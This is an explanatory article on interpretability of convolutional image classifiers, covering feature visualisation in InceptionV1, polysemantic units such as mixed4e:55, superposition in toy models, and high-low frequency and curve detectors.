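# Learned features in convolutional networks that do not match human parts

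## Convolutional units, feature visualisation and what counts as a natural part

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model used mainly on images. An image classifier of this type takes in a photograph and returns a label, such as "tabby cat" or "fireboat". It processes the photograph through a stack of layers, each of which turns the output of the layer below into a new set of measurements. Engineers choose the number and size of the layers, but training determines what each layer measures. During training, an algorithm adjusts millions of numerical weights until most of the labels are right.

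Some of these measurements match things a person would point at in the photograph, such as a wheel or a dog's snout, while others match nothing that anyone would have thought to list. It is a little surprising that any of them match, because training scores only the network's final category. *Curve Detectors*, a study of one family of internal detectors, notes that training gives a network no explicit incentive to form meaningful ones.

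### From a photograph to a grid of activations

A digital photograph reaches the network as a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer consists of filters, and each filter is a small block of weights, perhaps three positions high and three wide. The computer lays the filter over one patch of the grid, multiplies each value in the patch by the weight that sits on it, adds up the products and a constant, and sets the total to zero if it is negative. Then it shifts the filter along and does the same again until it has covered the whole grid. For filter $z$ at position $(x,y)$ the result, the filter's activation there, is

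$$h_{x,y,z} = \max\Big(0,\; b_z + \sum_{i,j,c} W_{z,i,j,c}\; a_{x+i,\,y+j,\,c}\Big)$$

where $a$ is the input to the layer, $c$ runs over the values at each position, $W$ holds the weights and $b_z$ is the constant. The weights are the same everywhere, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge in the top left corner responds to the same edge in the bottom right.

Each filter produces one grid of activations, called a channel, so a layer with 832 filters has 832 channels. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) pictures the stack of channels as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the channel. A unit, or neuron, is one channel, meaning a single detector that runs at every position, but usage varies. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) reserves "neuron" in its formulas for a channel at one position,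 while *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) uses it for the whole channel. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* uses "unit" for anything from a single position to an entire layer.

At one position in the image, the activations of the layer's 832 channels form a list of 832 numbers describing one patch. This list is a point in the layer's activation space, which has one axis per unit. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of units. If $v$ is the list of weights and $h_{x,y}$ is the list of activations at a position, the response along the direction is the dot product $h_{x,y}\cdot v=\sum_z v_z\,h_{x,y,z}$. A single unit is the special case with one non-zero weight. A feature is a property of the input that the network measures along some direction, whether or not anybody has a word for it.

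*Feature Visualization* gives a simple example of a direction that is not a unit. Adding a unit for black-and-white images to a unit for mosaics produced a black-and-white mosaic. The paper also reports that many random directions looked interpretable, but at a lower rate than single units, which is one reason to begin with units.

### Why InceptionV1

Much of the detailed work on units has used a single network, GoogLeNet, which later researchers often call InceptionV1. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) described it in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*. They built it for that year's ImageNet challenge, a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. Their winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks over 144 crops of each image. Its top-5 error was 6.67%, meaning that the right label was missing from its five best guesses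 for about one image in fifteen. A single network, which is what interpretability researchers study, had an error of 10.07% with one crop.

It has 22 layers with weights, most of them inside nine blocks labelled from 3a to 5b. Each block runs filters of three sizes (1×1, 3×3 and 5×5) alongside a pooling path that passes on the largest value in each neighbourhood, and stacks all the outputs. Further pooling between some of the blocks halves the grid's width and height. Block 3a outputs 256 units at 28×28 positions, block 4e 832 units at 14×14 positions, and block 5b 1,024 units at 7×7 positions. Each position in a higher block draws on a larger patch of the photograph. For one image, block 4e alone produces 14 × 14 × 832 = 163,072 activations. Researchers refer to a unit by its block and number. In *Learned Features*, the unit that responds most strongly to wheels is mixed4d:484, unit 484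 in block 4d.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses this network rather than a later, better one because its neurons seemed "unusually semantically meaningful", though the authors were still trying to find out why. The network is also small enough for a team to go through by hand. In his talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) said it had about 10,000 neurons, of which his team understood about 3,000 quite well, with roughly 80% coverage in the early layers.

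Researchers picked InceptionV1 because its units make sense, so its share of legible units is a poor guide to the share in other classifiers. The training data also influence which features a network learns. ImageNet's categories include about a hundred kinds of dog, and Olah and colleagues were not surprised to find many units for dog-related features.

### Feature visualisation, step by step

Past the first layer, a unit's weights are hard to interpret on their own, because they multiply the outputs of other units that nobody has explained yet. Feature visualisation avoids this problem by producing an image that makes the unit respond strongly.

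The network's weights stay fixed throughout. The program starts from an image of random noise, runs it through the network and reads off the unit's activation. Because the network is differentiable, the program can also compute a gradient, which gives, for every pixel, how much the activation would rise if that pixel's value rose slightly. It nudges all the pixels the way the gradient points and runs the new image through. The recipe in *Feature Visualization* repeats this 2,560 times. In the notation of *Learned Features*, the target for unit $z$ in layer $n$ is

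$$img^{*}=\arg\max_{img}\sum_{x,y}h_{n,x,y,z}(img)$$

The sum over positions lets the pattern turn up anywhere in the picture. Without the sum, the formula gives the best image for one position only. For a direction, the dot product $h_{x,y}\cdot v$ takes the place of the single activation. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, found it helpful to multiply that product by a power of the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which gives

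$$\frac{(h_{x,y}\cdot v)^{p+1}}{(\lVert h_{x,y}\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)^{p}}$$

A larger $p$ favours images whose activations point along $v$ over images that merely make a great many units fire at once.

On its own, the procedure fails because it produces an image full of noise and fine repeating patterns. The unit responds strongly to these patterns, but they do not occur in real photographs. *Feature Visualization* connects them with adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a classifier. The patterns seem to arise partly because pooling and convolutions that skip positions leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

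So researchers add constraints, called regularisers, which range from none at all to allowing only real photographs from the dataset. Frequency penalties are among the weaker ones. They penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at every step, and they suppress genuine edges along with the noise. Another method, transformation robustness, shifts the picture by up to 16 pixels before each step, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels, so that a pattern that depends on exact pixel alignment does little to activate the unit. Learned priors are stronger constraints, in which a second model trained on real images keeps the search among natural-looking pictures. They give the most photorealistic results, but it may be unclear what came from the unit and what came from the second model.

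The 2017 method also optimises the image in different coordinates, with the colours decorrelated and the spatial frequencies rescaled to equal energy. This seemed to make the pictures much better. The 2017 paper leaves open whether the change only speeds up the search or also acts as a hidden constraint.

Dataset examples, at the far end of the scale, are the real images, or crops of them, that make a unit respond most strongly. They are varied and come from the kind of images the network processes. A researcher can also look at images that excite the unit only moderately, which optimisation does not offer. The weakness of dataset examples is that they can't separate features that occur together. If the top images for a unit all contain a dog and a tennis ball, as in the example from *Learned Features*, a researcher can't tell from them whether the unit responds to the dog, the ball or both.

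Olah gives the example of the unit mixed4b:409. The images that activate it most show dog heads, which would fit a head detector, but equally a snout detector with a wide field of view or a detector for a type of fur that grows only on heads. A picture optimised to activate the unit had a snout, eyes and fur in a global arrangement, which favours the head detector. An optimised picture can settle such a question because everything in it is there to raise the activation. It cannot show how the unit behaves on ordinary photographs, so the two kinds of evidence work best together.

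Regularisers make feature visualisations legible by suppressing fine patterns. If a unit depends on those patterns when it processes real photographs, a well-regularised visualisation may leave out part of what the unit responds to.

#### The diversity term

A unit may respond to several different things, which a single optimised image does not show separately. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) gives the example of the output unit for "grocery store", which has to respond to both rows of produce and a storefront. Optimisation that ignores this blends the two, producing an image with colours and parts of objects that do not belong together.

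The remedy in *Feature Visualization* is to optimise several images at once and reward them for being different. For each image $a$ the program computes a table $G_a$, the Gram matrix, whose entry for channels $i$ and $j$ is $\sum_{x,y}h_{x,y,i}\,h_{x,y,j}$. The entry is large when both channels are active in the same places. The table thus records which patterns occur together and discards where in the picture they occur. The program then adds to the objective

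$$C_{\text{diversity}}=-\sum_{a}\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\cdot\mathrm{vec}(G_b)}{\lVert\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\rVert\,\lVert\mathrm{vec}(G_b)\rVert}$$

where $\mathrm{vec}$ writes the table out as one long list. The term is greatest when the tables have least in common.

Unit mixed4a:143 shows how the diversity term helps. Without it, the single optimised picture contains two eyes and downward curves, and looks like the top of a dog's head. With it, some of the pictures have no eyes and one has upward curves. This suggests that the unit responds to fur texture, and the dataset examples broadly support that reading. They include a spoon whose colour and texture are close enough to dog fur to activate the unit. However, optimising for diversity can add unrelated objects to a picture, often eyes, and can divide the range of things a unit responds to in unnatural ways.

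However good feature visualisations become, a person still has to interpret them. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a review of the field, calls this a major limitation because the interpretation is subjective and the method's inventors typically do it. Later experiments measured how reliable such interpretations are.

### Edges, textures, parts, objects

The pictures, arranged by layer, suggest that the network builds complex features from simpler ones. Google Research's blog post *Feature Visualization* (2017), which announced the longer article of the same name, describes the network as detecting edges, then building textures from the edges, patterns from the textures and parts of objects from the patterns. The catalogue of units in the article's appendix fits this description fairly well. Block 3a has small textures, and those in 3b are more complex but still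 local. Block 4a, which follows a pooling step, has dog eyes, bookshelves and lettering.

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* traces features through the network's layers to its output labels. In block 4c its pictures show eyes, leaves and water, which many categories share, and in 5b they are close to the categories themselves. The patterns in 4d that contributed most to "fireboat" were windows, cranes and water. Sand and water were separate patterns in 4c, both counting towards "sandbar", and had merged into one by 5b. Olah and colleagues later read the weights between units and reported a dog head that the network assembles from eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and a car unit that combines wheels at the bottom of the area it covers with car windows at the top.

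These examples are good evidence that the account holds for some units, but they are also the successful cases. Olah and colleagues themselves note that sceptics in the literature argue that networks depend mainly on texture, local structure or patterns people cannot perceive, and they grant that many units are mysterious at first.

### The "alien" remark of 2018

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* is a much-cited source for the idea that some features might lie beyond human vocabulary. It proposes labelling units with pictures instead of words and gives three reasons why words are inadequate. First, words lose detail even when the idea is familiar. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which appear to respond to slightly different degrees of droop, lengths of ear and surroundings, but "floppy ear" describes them all. Second, some familiar sights lack a good short description,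 such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. Third, the network may learn abstractions that "appear alien to us", for which natural language would fail entirely.

The article gives examples for the ears and the light but none for the alien abstractions. Its claim about those abstractions, which it hedges with "may", was a conjecture about language in 2018.

### A test for natural parts

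The ears and the light also show that agreement between people is a better criterion for a natural part than having a name. The light on the water has no common name, yet people could point to it and agree on where it is. A natural part is a region or property of an object that people pick out and agree on without having seen the network.

Researchers could test this by asking several people who know nothing of the network to outline the parts and properties they notice in a set of photographs, then keeping the outlines on which they largely agree. When the network processes the same photographs, a unit matches a natural part if it is active inside the outlines of one part or property and inactive elsewhere. The people must not see the network's pictures first, because anyone who has just looked at a unit's twenty strongest images can usually find something the images have in common.

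A unit can pass the test to a greater or lesser degree, and the result depends on who is asked. A dog breeder, for example, might well distinguish types of ear that most people would group together. The test is also stricter than the standard for a "meaningful" feature in *Zoom In*, which requires only that the feature genuinely respond to some property a person can articulate, perhaps after weeks of study. A unit can fail the test in four ways.

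1. It is coherent but unfamiliar. Whatever drives the unit has something in common that a person can learn to see, but nobody would have outlined it beforehand.
2. It mixes unrelated things. Such units are called polysemantic, and the standard example is mixed4e:55, which responds to cats, foxes and cars.
3. It tracks texture or local statistics in place of a part. Unit mixed4a:143 looked like a dog-head detector until the diversity term produced pictures without eyes, and it turned out to respond mostly to fur texture.
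4. It tracks something people cannot see, such as a pattern in the pixel values too faint for the eye. People can draw no outline to compare it with, and regularised pictures tend to leave it out.

The cases that follow fall under these four, and some units fail in more than one way. Sorting units by eye is slow. InceptionV1's nine blocks output over 5,000 units, and *Learned Features* estimates that showing each one with its positive and negative visualisations and eight dataset examples takes more than 50,000 images.

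That work matters most to someone who has to vouch for a classifier. A safety audit checks, before or during a model's use, whether the model relies on anything that would make it fail or do harm. Auditing an image classifier's internal features means finding out what its units and directions respond to, and whether its decisions can safely depend on them.

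## A unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars

Mixed4e:55, the polysemantic unit mentioned above, is unit 55 in the seventh of InceptionV1's nine blocks. *Feature Visualization* presents three kinds of evidence about it. The first is a single optimised image, which reveals little about a unit with several triggers. The second is a set of images optimised with the diversity term, which show cats and foxes, but also cars.

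The third kind of evidence is the dataset examples. The diversity term sometimes adds unrelated objects to optimised pictures, and a car could be one of them. The dataset examples are harder to dismiss because they are real photographs, with nothing added by an optimiser. Based on all the evidence, the article describes the unit as responding to two types of animal face and to car bodies.

In 2020 Olah and colleagues reported that the same unit responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Unlike the earlier list, theirs includes cat legs but not foxes. People made both lists by looking at pictures, and either could be incomplete.

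The 2017 article contrasts this unit with unit 9 of block 5a, whose diverse pictures show several kinds of ball. No single idea like "ball" covers both cats and cars, and the article concludes that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network. Someone labelling the network one unit at a time would have to label unit 55 with a list, which wouldn't explain why one unit responds to everything on it. The article suggests looking at combinations of units instead, but concedes that its authors had almost no clue how to choose meaningful combinations, or whether any were particularly meaningful.

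### Whether cats and cars share something

Another interpretation of the same pictures is that the unit may measure a property that cats and cars share but people overlook. A car seen from the front has a headlight on either side of its grille, and a cat's face has an eye on either side of its nose, so a detector for that arrangement would respond to both. The shared property could also be one that people have no concept for, just as bats, whales and mice would look like an arbitrary list to someone who had never heard of mammals.

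Olah and colleagues rejected this reading. Their pictures show the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, with no subtle shared feature. This is a good answer to the headlight theory, because an image optimised for two round things beside a central one wouldn't have to include whiskers, and legs don't have that arrangement.

It is a weaker answer to the general objection, because the diversity term can split one continuous range of images into groups that look distinct. And if fur and polished metal shared some fine pattern that drove the unit, the regularisers might have removed it from the pictures.

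A stronger test than looking at the pictures is to check which units in the layer below produce the response. If one shared property drives the unit, broadly the same lower units should produce its response to both cats and cars. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran this kind of check on ResNet-50, another convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet. They began with channels in its penultimate layer that mattered to more than one category. For each category, they calculated how much every channel in the layer below contributed to the upper channel's activation by multiplying the lower channel's activation by the gradient. They then averaged the results over the category's training images, which gave one list of contributions per category. The cosine of the angle between two lists measures how much the two categories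 rely on the same lower channels, with 1 meaning that they use them in the same proportions.

Channel 1660 responds strongly to digital clocks and to cauliflowers, and its two lists had a cosine of 0.47. The researchers then split the channel in two. They made two copies and cut from each the incoming connections that mainly served the other category. A third channel subtracts whatever the copies would otherwise count twice, so the total still equals the original activation. On photographs that had played no part in the split, one copy behaved like the original channel for clocks and barely responded to cauliflowers, while the other did the reverse. They repeated this for every channel in the layer that met their criterion:

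| | Images of the first category | Images of the second category |
|---|---|---|
| First copy | 114% of the original activation | −9% |
| Second copy | −21% | 125% |
| Third channel | 0% | 0% |

A channel that measured a single shared property should be hard to divide so cleanly. The result applies to unit 55 only by analogy, because it comes from a different network. Hesse and colleagues also set the threshold themselves, a cosine below 0.5, and 0.47 barely meets it. Clocks and cauliflowers still share a fair number of lower channels.

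*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) does the same without category labels. The method collects the image patches that excite a unit most, measures how much each lower unit contributed to the response to each patch, and groups patches with similar contributions. It then divides the unit's incoming weights among subunits, one per group. The subunits' activations add up exactly to the original unit's before any ReLU (the step that sets negative values to zero). The researchers applied the method to several models, including DINOv2, a vision model of the newer transformer type. The images that excited the subunits most were more coherent than those that excited the original units most.

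Both methods assume that different things activate a unit through different lower units. Different views of the same thing can also do this, so separate pathways do not prove that a unit responds to different things. InceptionV1, for example, has a dog-head unit that combines a pathway for left-facing heads with one for right-facing heads. Olah and colleagues call any unit with several distinct triggers multifaceted, and polysemantic only if the triggers are unrelated.

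Tracing can separate a unit's triggers, but a person still has to decide whether they belong together. This is easy for the ball unit, since people already group golf balls with footballs. A unit that responded only to cats and foxes would also count as detecting one kind of thing, furry faces with pointed ears, but unit 55 is polysemantic because it also responds to cars.

### From a clean car detector to dog units

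The best clue to why training produces such mixtures comes from the car detector mentioned earlier, which is in block 4c of InceptionV1 and combines windows above with wheels below. Olah and colleagues describe it as a pure unit, one that responds only to cars.

The next block spreads the car signal over a number of units that seem mainly to do something else, many of them dog detectors, rather than having a car unit of its own.

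The network had already isolated cars in layer 4c before it mixed them with dogs, which suggests that the mixing was not caused by a failure to separate the two features. Olah and colleagues infer that mixing saves units. A layer has a fixed number of them, and a car signal carried by existing dog units doesn't need a unit of its own. As long as cars and dogs do not appear together, a later layer can still recover the dog signal accurately. They called this arrangement superposition.

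The weights show that the network spreads its car feature across several units, but the idea that this saves units is an interpretation, which Olah and colleagues present as a belief. One way to test it would be to retrain the network with a wider block 4d and see whether a dedicated car unit appears. The circuit doesn't include unit 55, which is one block further up, but it shows that the network mixes cars with furry animals at about that depth, after first representing them separately.

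### Three features in two units

A layer with $n$ units can have at most $n$ directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more than $n$ features, some of their directions must overlap, and a measurement along one direction picks up part of another feature. Researchers call this interference. It can be small in a large layer, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$.

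The smallest interesting case has three features and two units. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses it for three colours, but the features could just as well be dog, car and lamp. Their directions point 120 degrees apart:

$$w_{\text{dog}}=(1,\,0),\qquad w_{\text{car}}=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad w_{\text{lamp}}=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

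The dot product of any two of the directions is $-\tfrac12$. The stored activations are the sum of the directions of the features that are present. The value read back for a feature is the dot product of those activations with its direction, or zero if that is negative.

| Present at strength 1 | Activations of the two units | Dot products (dog, car, lamp) | Final readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | $(1,\ 0)$ | $1,\ -\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac12$ | $1,\ 0,\ 0$ |
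| Dog and car | $(\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ | $\tfrac12,\ \tfrac12,\ -1$ | $\tfrac12,\ \tfrac12,\ 0$ |
| All three | $(0,\ 0)$ | $0,\ 0,\ 0$ | $0,\ 0,\ 0$ |

With only the dog present, the interference is negative, the last step removes it, and the readout is exactly right. With a dog and a car, the readout still picks out the correct two features but gives each half its true strength. With all three present, the directions cancel and the activations are the same as for an empty patch. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that no decoder could tell a patch with all three from an empty one.

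The individual units make little sense in this arrangement. A dog pushes the first unit up, while a car or a lamp pushes it down. The second ignores dogs and responds to cars and lamps in opposite ways. The three features are perfectly distinct, but only along their own directions. (The example simplifies one thing, since its units can take negative values and InceptionV1's can't.)

The benefit of sharing a dimension depends on how often the features occur together. Shi and colleagues work through an even smaller case, with two features sharing one dimension. Suppose each feature is either present or absent, independently, with probability $p$. If the layer stores the first feature and ignores the second, its expected squared error is $p$, because it is wrong whenever the second feature appears. If it gives the two features opposite signs, it is wrong only when both appear together, but it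 then gets both wrong, so the expected error is $2p^2$. Sharing is better whenever $p$ is below one half. For features that each appear in one patch in a hundred, sharing reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

### What sparsity did in trained toy models

The calculation shows that sharing can pay, but not that training would find it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested this with very small networks and artificial data. Each input was a list $x$ of $n$ invented features. A feature was zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then reconstruct it:

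$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction for feature $i$, and $b$ is a list of constants. Training minimised $\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x_i')^2$, where $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ matters. The researchers had made the features, so they could check exactly which ones the network stored. Nobody can do this with photographs.

One set of runs used 20 features and 5 dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network kept the five most important, gave them directions at right angles and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, it stored more than five. The less important ones overlapped first, initially in pairs pointing in opposite directions. A version without the final ReLU stored no more than five at any sparsity, because it could not remove the interference between overlapping features.

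The overlapping features settled into regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured how much room each one received with

$$D_i=\frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. In the example of the dog, car and lamp, each feature gets $1/(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14)=\tfrac23$ of a dimension, which is two dimensions shared equally among three features. When the researchers trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, many features did cluster at ⅔, in triangles. Others clustered at ½ (opposite pairs), ¾ (tetrahedra) and ⅖ (pentagons). Elhage and colleagues suspected that this tidy geometry was at least partly peculiar to their toy model.

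Two further results are more relevant to unit 55. The first is that the networks tended to represent features with interference if they never occurred together, but at right angles, if there was room, when they usually did. Cats and cars seldom fill the same patch of a photograph, so this result suggests that their features are likely to interfere. The second result comes from networks that also had a ReLU on the hidden layer, which makes their units more like those of a convolutional layer. With 10 features and 5 units, low sparsity produced units dedicated to one feature, high sparsity produced mixed units, and some networks had both kinds, as InceptionV1 does. Still, Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

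### Other causes, and tests in vision networks

Superposition isn't the only possible cause of a unit like 55. If two features have directions at right angles, each matching one unit, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes both units respond to both features. This happens even though the layer has enough room for both features, and rotating the directions back would separate them completely. Mixing can also arise by accident. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on networks with at least as many units as features. Random starting weights sometimes placed several features on one unit, and noise or a training penalty that favours sparse activations could keep them there. According to the survey, nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes to the mixed units of a trained network.

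How to undo the mixing depends on its cause. If rotation is the cause, a better choice of axes gives each feature its own axis. With superposition, there are more features than axes, so no rotation can give every feature its own.

Recent tests in vision networks are indirect and rely on adversarial examples. If feature directions overlap, a tiny change to the image can push slightly along many of them at once, and the interference may add up in one place. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to such changes more than tripled as superposition formed. Shi and colleagues report a follow-up by Stevinson and colleagues (2026). On artificial data with as many dimensions as classes, the learned directions were at right angles and all 1,000 attacks failed. Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers with a deliberately narrow layer on CIFAR-10, a collection of small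 photographs in ten categories. The narrower the layer, the better the overlaps between class directions matched the attacks.

Those experiments support the idea that crowding causes interference and that interference has consequences. But the overlapping directions belonged to the output classes, so the results provide little evidence about hidden units.

Other researchers have used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as sums of learned directions, to try to estimate the crowding inside a network. According to the survey, their results disagree. Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that the autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately in versions of the classifier ResNet18 that were harder to fool, which would be consistent with those versions storing fewer overlapping features. Bereska and colleagues (2025) used a different measure and found that the estimated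 number of features could rise as networks became harder to fool.

Superposition is established in toy models and is a plausible explanation for InceptionV1's car circuit. Nobody has yet shown that it explains most mixed units in convolutional classifiers, or unit 55 in particular.

### Twenty-five connections in one weight

Mixed units make circuits hard to trace. When a wheel unit has a positive weight into a car unit, a researcher can infer that the network treats wheels as evidence for cars. But if the lower and upper units each have five meanings, the connection between them represents 25 possible links, and Olah and colleagues point out that nobody can consider them individually. Some of the links may be useful, while others exist only because the features share units. A dog unit that also carries the car signal will pass some of that signal to every unit it feeds, including units unrelated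 to cars.

Knowing the directions of the features would help. If $u$ is the direction of a feature in the lower layer, $v$ is the direction of one in the upper layer and $W$ is the table of weights between the layers, the strength of the link between the two features is $v^{\top}Wu$, ignoring the ReLU. This sum runs over all the units involved, so an accidental contribution through one unit can cancel against others. But overlapping directions still leave some accidental links, even when a researcher knows every direction exactly.

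*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note, calls these leftovers interference weights. It describes them as a central obstacle to explaining a whole model, but less of an obstacle to explaining the model's response to a single input. Most features are absent from any one photograph, so a researcher studying that photograph can ignore most of the 25 links, but a researcher making a claim about every photograph the network might process has to consider all of them.

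## Coherent features that nobody had listed in advance

A unit can respond to only one kind of thing even if it matches no natural part. The best-documented example is a family of fifteen units in block 3a of InceptionV1. Each responds to image patches that are finely detailed on one side and smooth on the other. Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) described the family in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* and said they would not have expected to find it.

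### Spatial frequency

The spatial frequency of a pattern is the number of times it repeats per unit of distance. The simplest pattern is a grating of light and dark stripes, whose brightness at horizontal position $x$ is

$$I(x)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cos(2\pi f x)$$

If $f$ is 0.25 cycles per pixel, the stripes repeat every four pixels. If $f$ is 0.01, they repeat every hundred, and a small patch of the grating looks almost uniform. Real surfaces mix many frequencies. Fur, gravel and printed text have strong high frequencies, while a clear sky has hardly any. Blur removes high frequencies first, so an out-of-focus hedge behind a sharp face can look as smooth as a wall.

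People asked to outline the parts of a photograph would not mark the boundaries between detailed and smooth areas. But they might well outline a bird in front of a blurred hedge, and that outline would nearly coincide with such a boundary. The evidence therefore has to show that the units respond to the change in spatial frequency and not to the bird's outline.

### Pictures, photographs and drawn patterns

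The optimised pictures for these units all have a dense pattern on one side and a flat area on the other. For unit mixed3a:136, Schubert and colleagues also used the diversity term, and the contrast remained in every picture. If the unit responded equally well to something else, some of the pictures would probably have shown it.

The dataset examples for the same unit are more varied. Many show a sharp object in front of a blurred background, such as the lattice of a microphone or the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. But the unit also responds to the text of a watermark and to the place where the brushed metal of an MP3 player meets its shiny screen. The frequency changes in both places, but no object ends there, so the unit is not simply a detector of object boundaries.

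Photographs always contain more than a change in frequency, so the researchers also drew test images in which a fine pattern meets a coarse one. They rotated the arrangement through a full circle, varied the ratio between the two frequencies, and plotted every unit's response as tuning curves, a standard tool in neuroscience. Each unit responded only to a limited range of orientations, and together the units covered all 360 degrees. Because the drawn images contain no birds or microphones, they are the cleanest evidence that the units respond to the change in frequency.

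### Two groups of lower units

The network could build such a detector in at least two ways. It could combine lower units that already respond to a texture contrast in a particular direction, or it could take lower units that respond to texture regardless of direction and place them side by side. We can find out which it does by examining the weights.

Schubert and colleagues examined the weights from conv2d2, the convolutional layer just below block 3a, to the high-low detector mixed3a:110. Most of the conv2d2 units fell roughly into two groups. The first group excited the detector from the left of its window and inhibited it from the right, and the second did the reverse. The other high-low detectors used the same two groups, arranged at different angles.

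To check the grouping, the researchers factorised the weights. In the notation used earlier, $W_{z,i,j,c}$ is the weight from lower unit $c$ to detector $z$ at position $(i,j)$ in the window. The factorisation approximates the whole table with two terms:

$$W_{z,i,j,c}\approx s^{H}_{z,i,j}\,f^{H}_{c}+s^{L}_{z,i,j}\,f^{L}_{c}$$

The lists $f^H$ and $f^L$ give each lower unit's non-negative share in the two groups. The maps $s^H$ and $s^L$ can have either sign and show where each group excites or inhibits the detector. An image optimised for $f^H$ contained fine detail all over, and one optimised for $f^L$ was smooth. When both groups were tested on drawn images of a single frequency, one responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, and neither response depended much on orientation.

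The two maps turned out to be almost mirror images, with $s^L\approx -s^H$. If $H_{i,j}$ and $L_{i,j}$ are the two groups' total responses at a position, the detector's activation is therefore approximately

$$h_z\approx\max\Big(0,\;b_z+\sum_{i,j}s^{H}_{z,i,j}\,(H_{i,j}-L_{i,j})\Big)$$

$s^H$ is positive on one side of the window and negative on the other, so a texture that fills the whole window adds about as much to the sum on one side as it subtracts on the other. The sum is large only when the positive side is detailed and the negative side is smooth.

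The high-frequency group also responds slightly to bright greens and magentas, which may explain why the detectors' optimised pictures contain those colours. Block 3a passes its input through a narrow layer before the 3×3 filters, which gives it much the same structure as the factorisation. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain why the groups are so clean, but they found similar groups in networks without the narrow layer.

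The lower unit conv2d2:181 already responds to a contrast between textures, but its weights into mixed3a:70 follow the pattern of the high-frequency group. If the network used the unit as a ready-made detector, those weights should form a positive stripe down the middle of the window.

### From a change in frequency to the edge of an object

The next block, 3b, combines the high-low detectors with other evidence to find object boundaries. Schubert and colleagues ranked the units in 3b by the overall size of their weights from the fifteen detectors. Of the top twenty, eight help detect boundaries of some kind. The others include units for line-like and curve-like shapes, bumps and textures.

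Unit mixed3b:345 responds to vertical boundaries between objects. It takes input from units that detect edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines, and from high-low detectors. It has positive weights from high-low detectors that respond to detail on the left and from those that respond to detail on the right. This makes sense for a boundary detector, because an object can be more or less detailed than its background.

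Negative weights are useful too. Some high-low detectors inhibit unit mixed3b:314, which responds to two boundaries at once. A frequency change in those places would mean the surface is broken where it should be continuous.

The later use makes the feature look less strange. Cameras blur whatever is out of focus, and photographers usually focus on the subject, so a drop in detail often marks the subject's edge. Entezari and Bair (2019) cite earlier work showing that blur and low-frequency gradients carry much information about a scene and that people can use blur to judge depth. The feature was new to the researchers cataloguing the network and would be missing from a list of object parts, but vision scientists already knew the cue behind it.

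### Curve detectors and seven kinds of evidence

Curve detectors make a useful comparison because everyone expected them. Neuroscientists had already found them in animals, and it is easy to see how a network could build a curve from short edges. The ones Olah and colleagues concentrated on are in block 3b of InceptionV1 and respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. The researchers gave seven arguments that these units really detect curves:

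1. Images optimised to excite the units reliably contain curves.
2. The photographs that excite a unit most contain curves at the expected angle. Those that excite it moderately tend to have flawed curves, or curves at a slightly different angle.
3. Drawn curves excite a unit only near its preferred orientation, across a range of curvatures and backgrounds. Straight lines and sharp corners do not excite it strongly.
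4. When the researchers rotate a photograph that excites one unit, its response fades and the response of the unit for the next orientation grows.
5. The incoming weights form a recognisable method for detecting curves. At each point along the curve, earlier curve units with a matching orientation excite the detector, and those with the opposite orientation inhibit it.
6. The units that receive the detectors' output respond to things that involve curves, such as circles, spirals and rounded surfaces.
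7. The researchers set all the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, following their own explanation, and it largely reproduced the behaviour of the original units.

The last three arguments matter most when a feature is unfamiliar. A person who misreads the pictures may misread the photographs in the same way, but checking the incoming weights would probably expose the mistake, and a hand-built circuit based on it would probably fail. Olah and colleagues point out that even all seven arguments together do not rule out a curve detector occasionally responding to something else.

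They also thought that all seven would work for high-low frequency detectors with some adjustment. The 2021 study covers most of them, but it rotates drawn patterns instead of photographs and doesn't report a hand-built circuit, which is the most demanding test. Apart from that gap, the evidence for this unexpected feature is nearly as broad as for the expected one.

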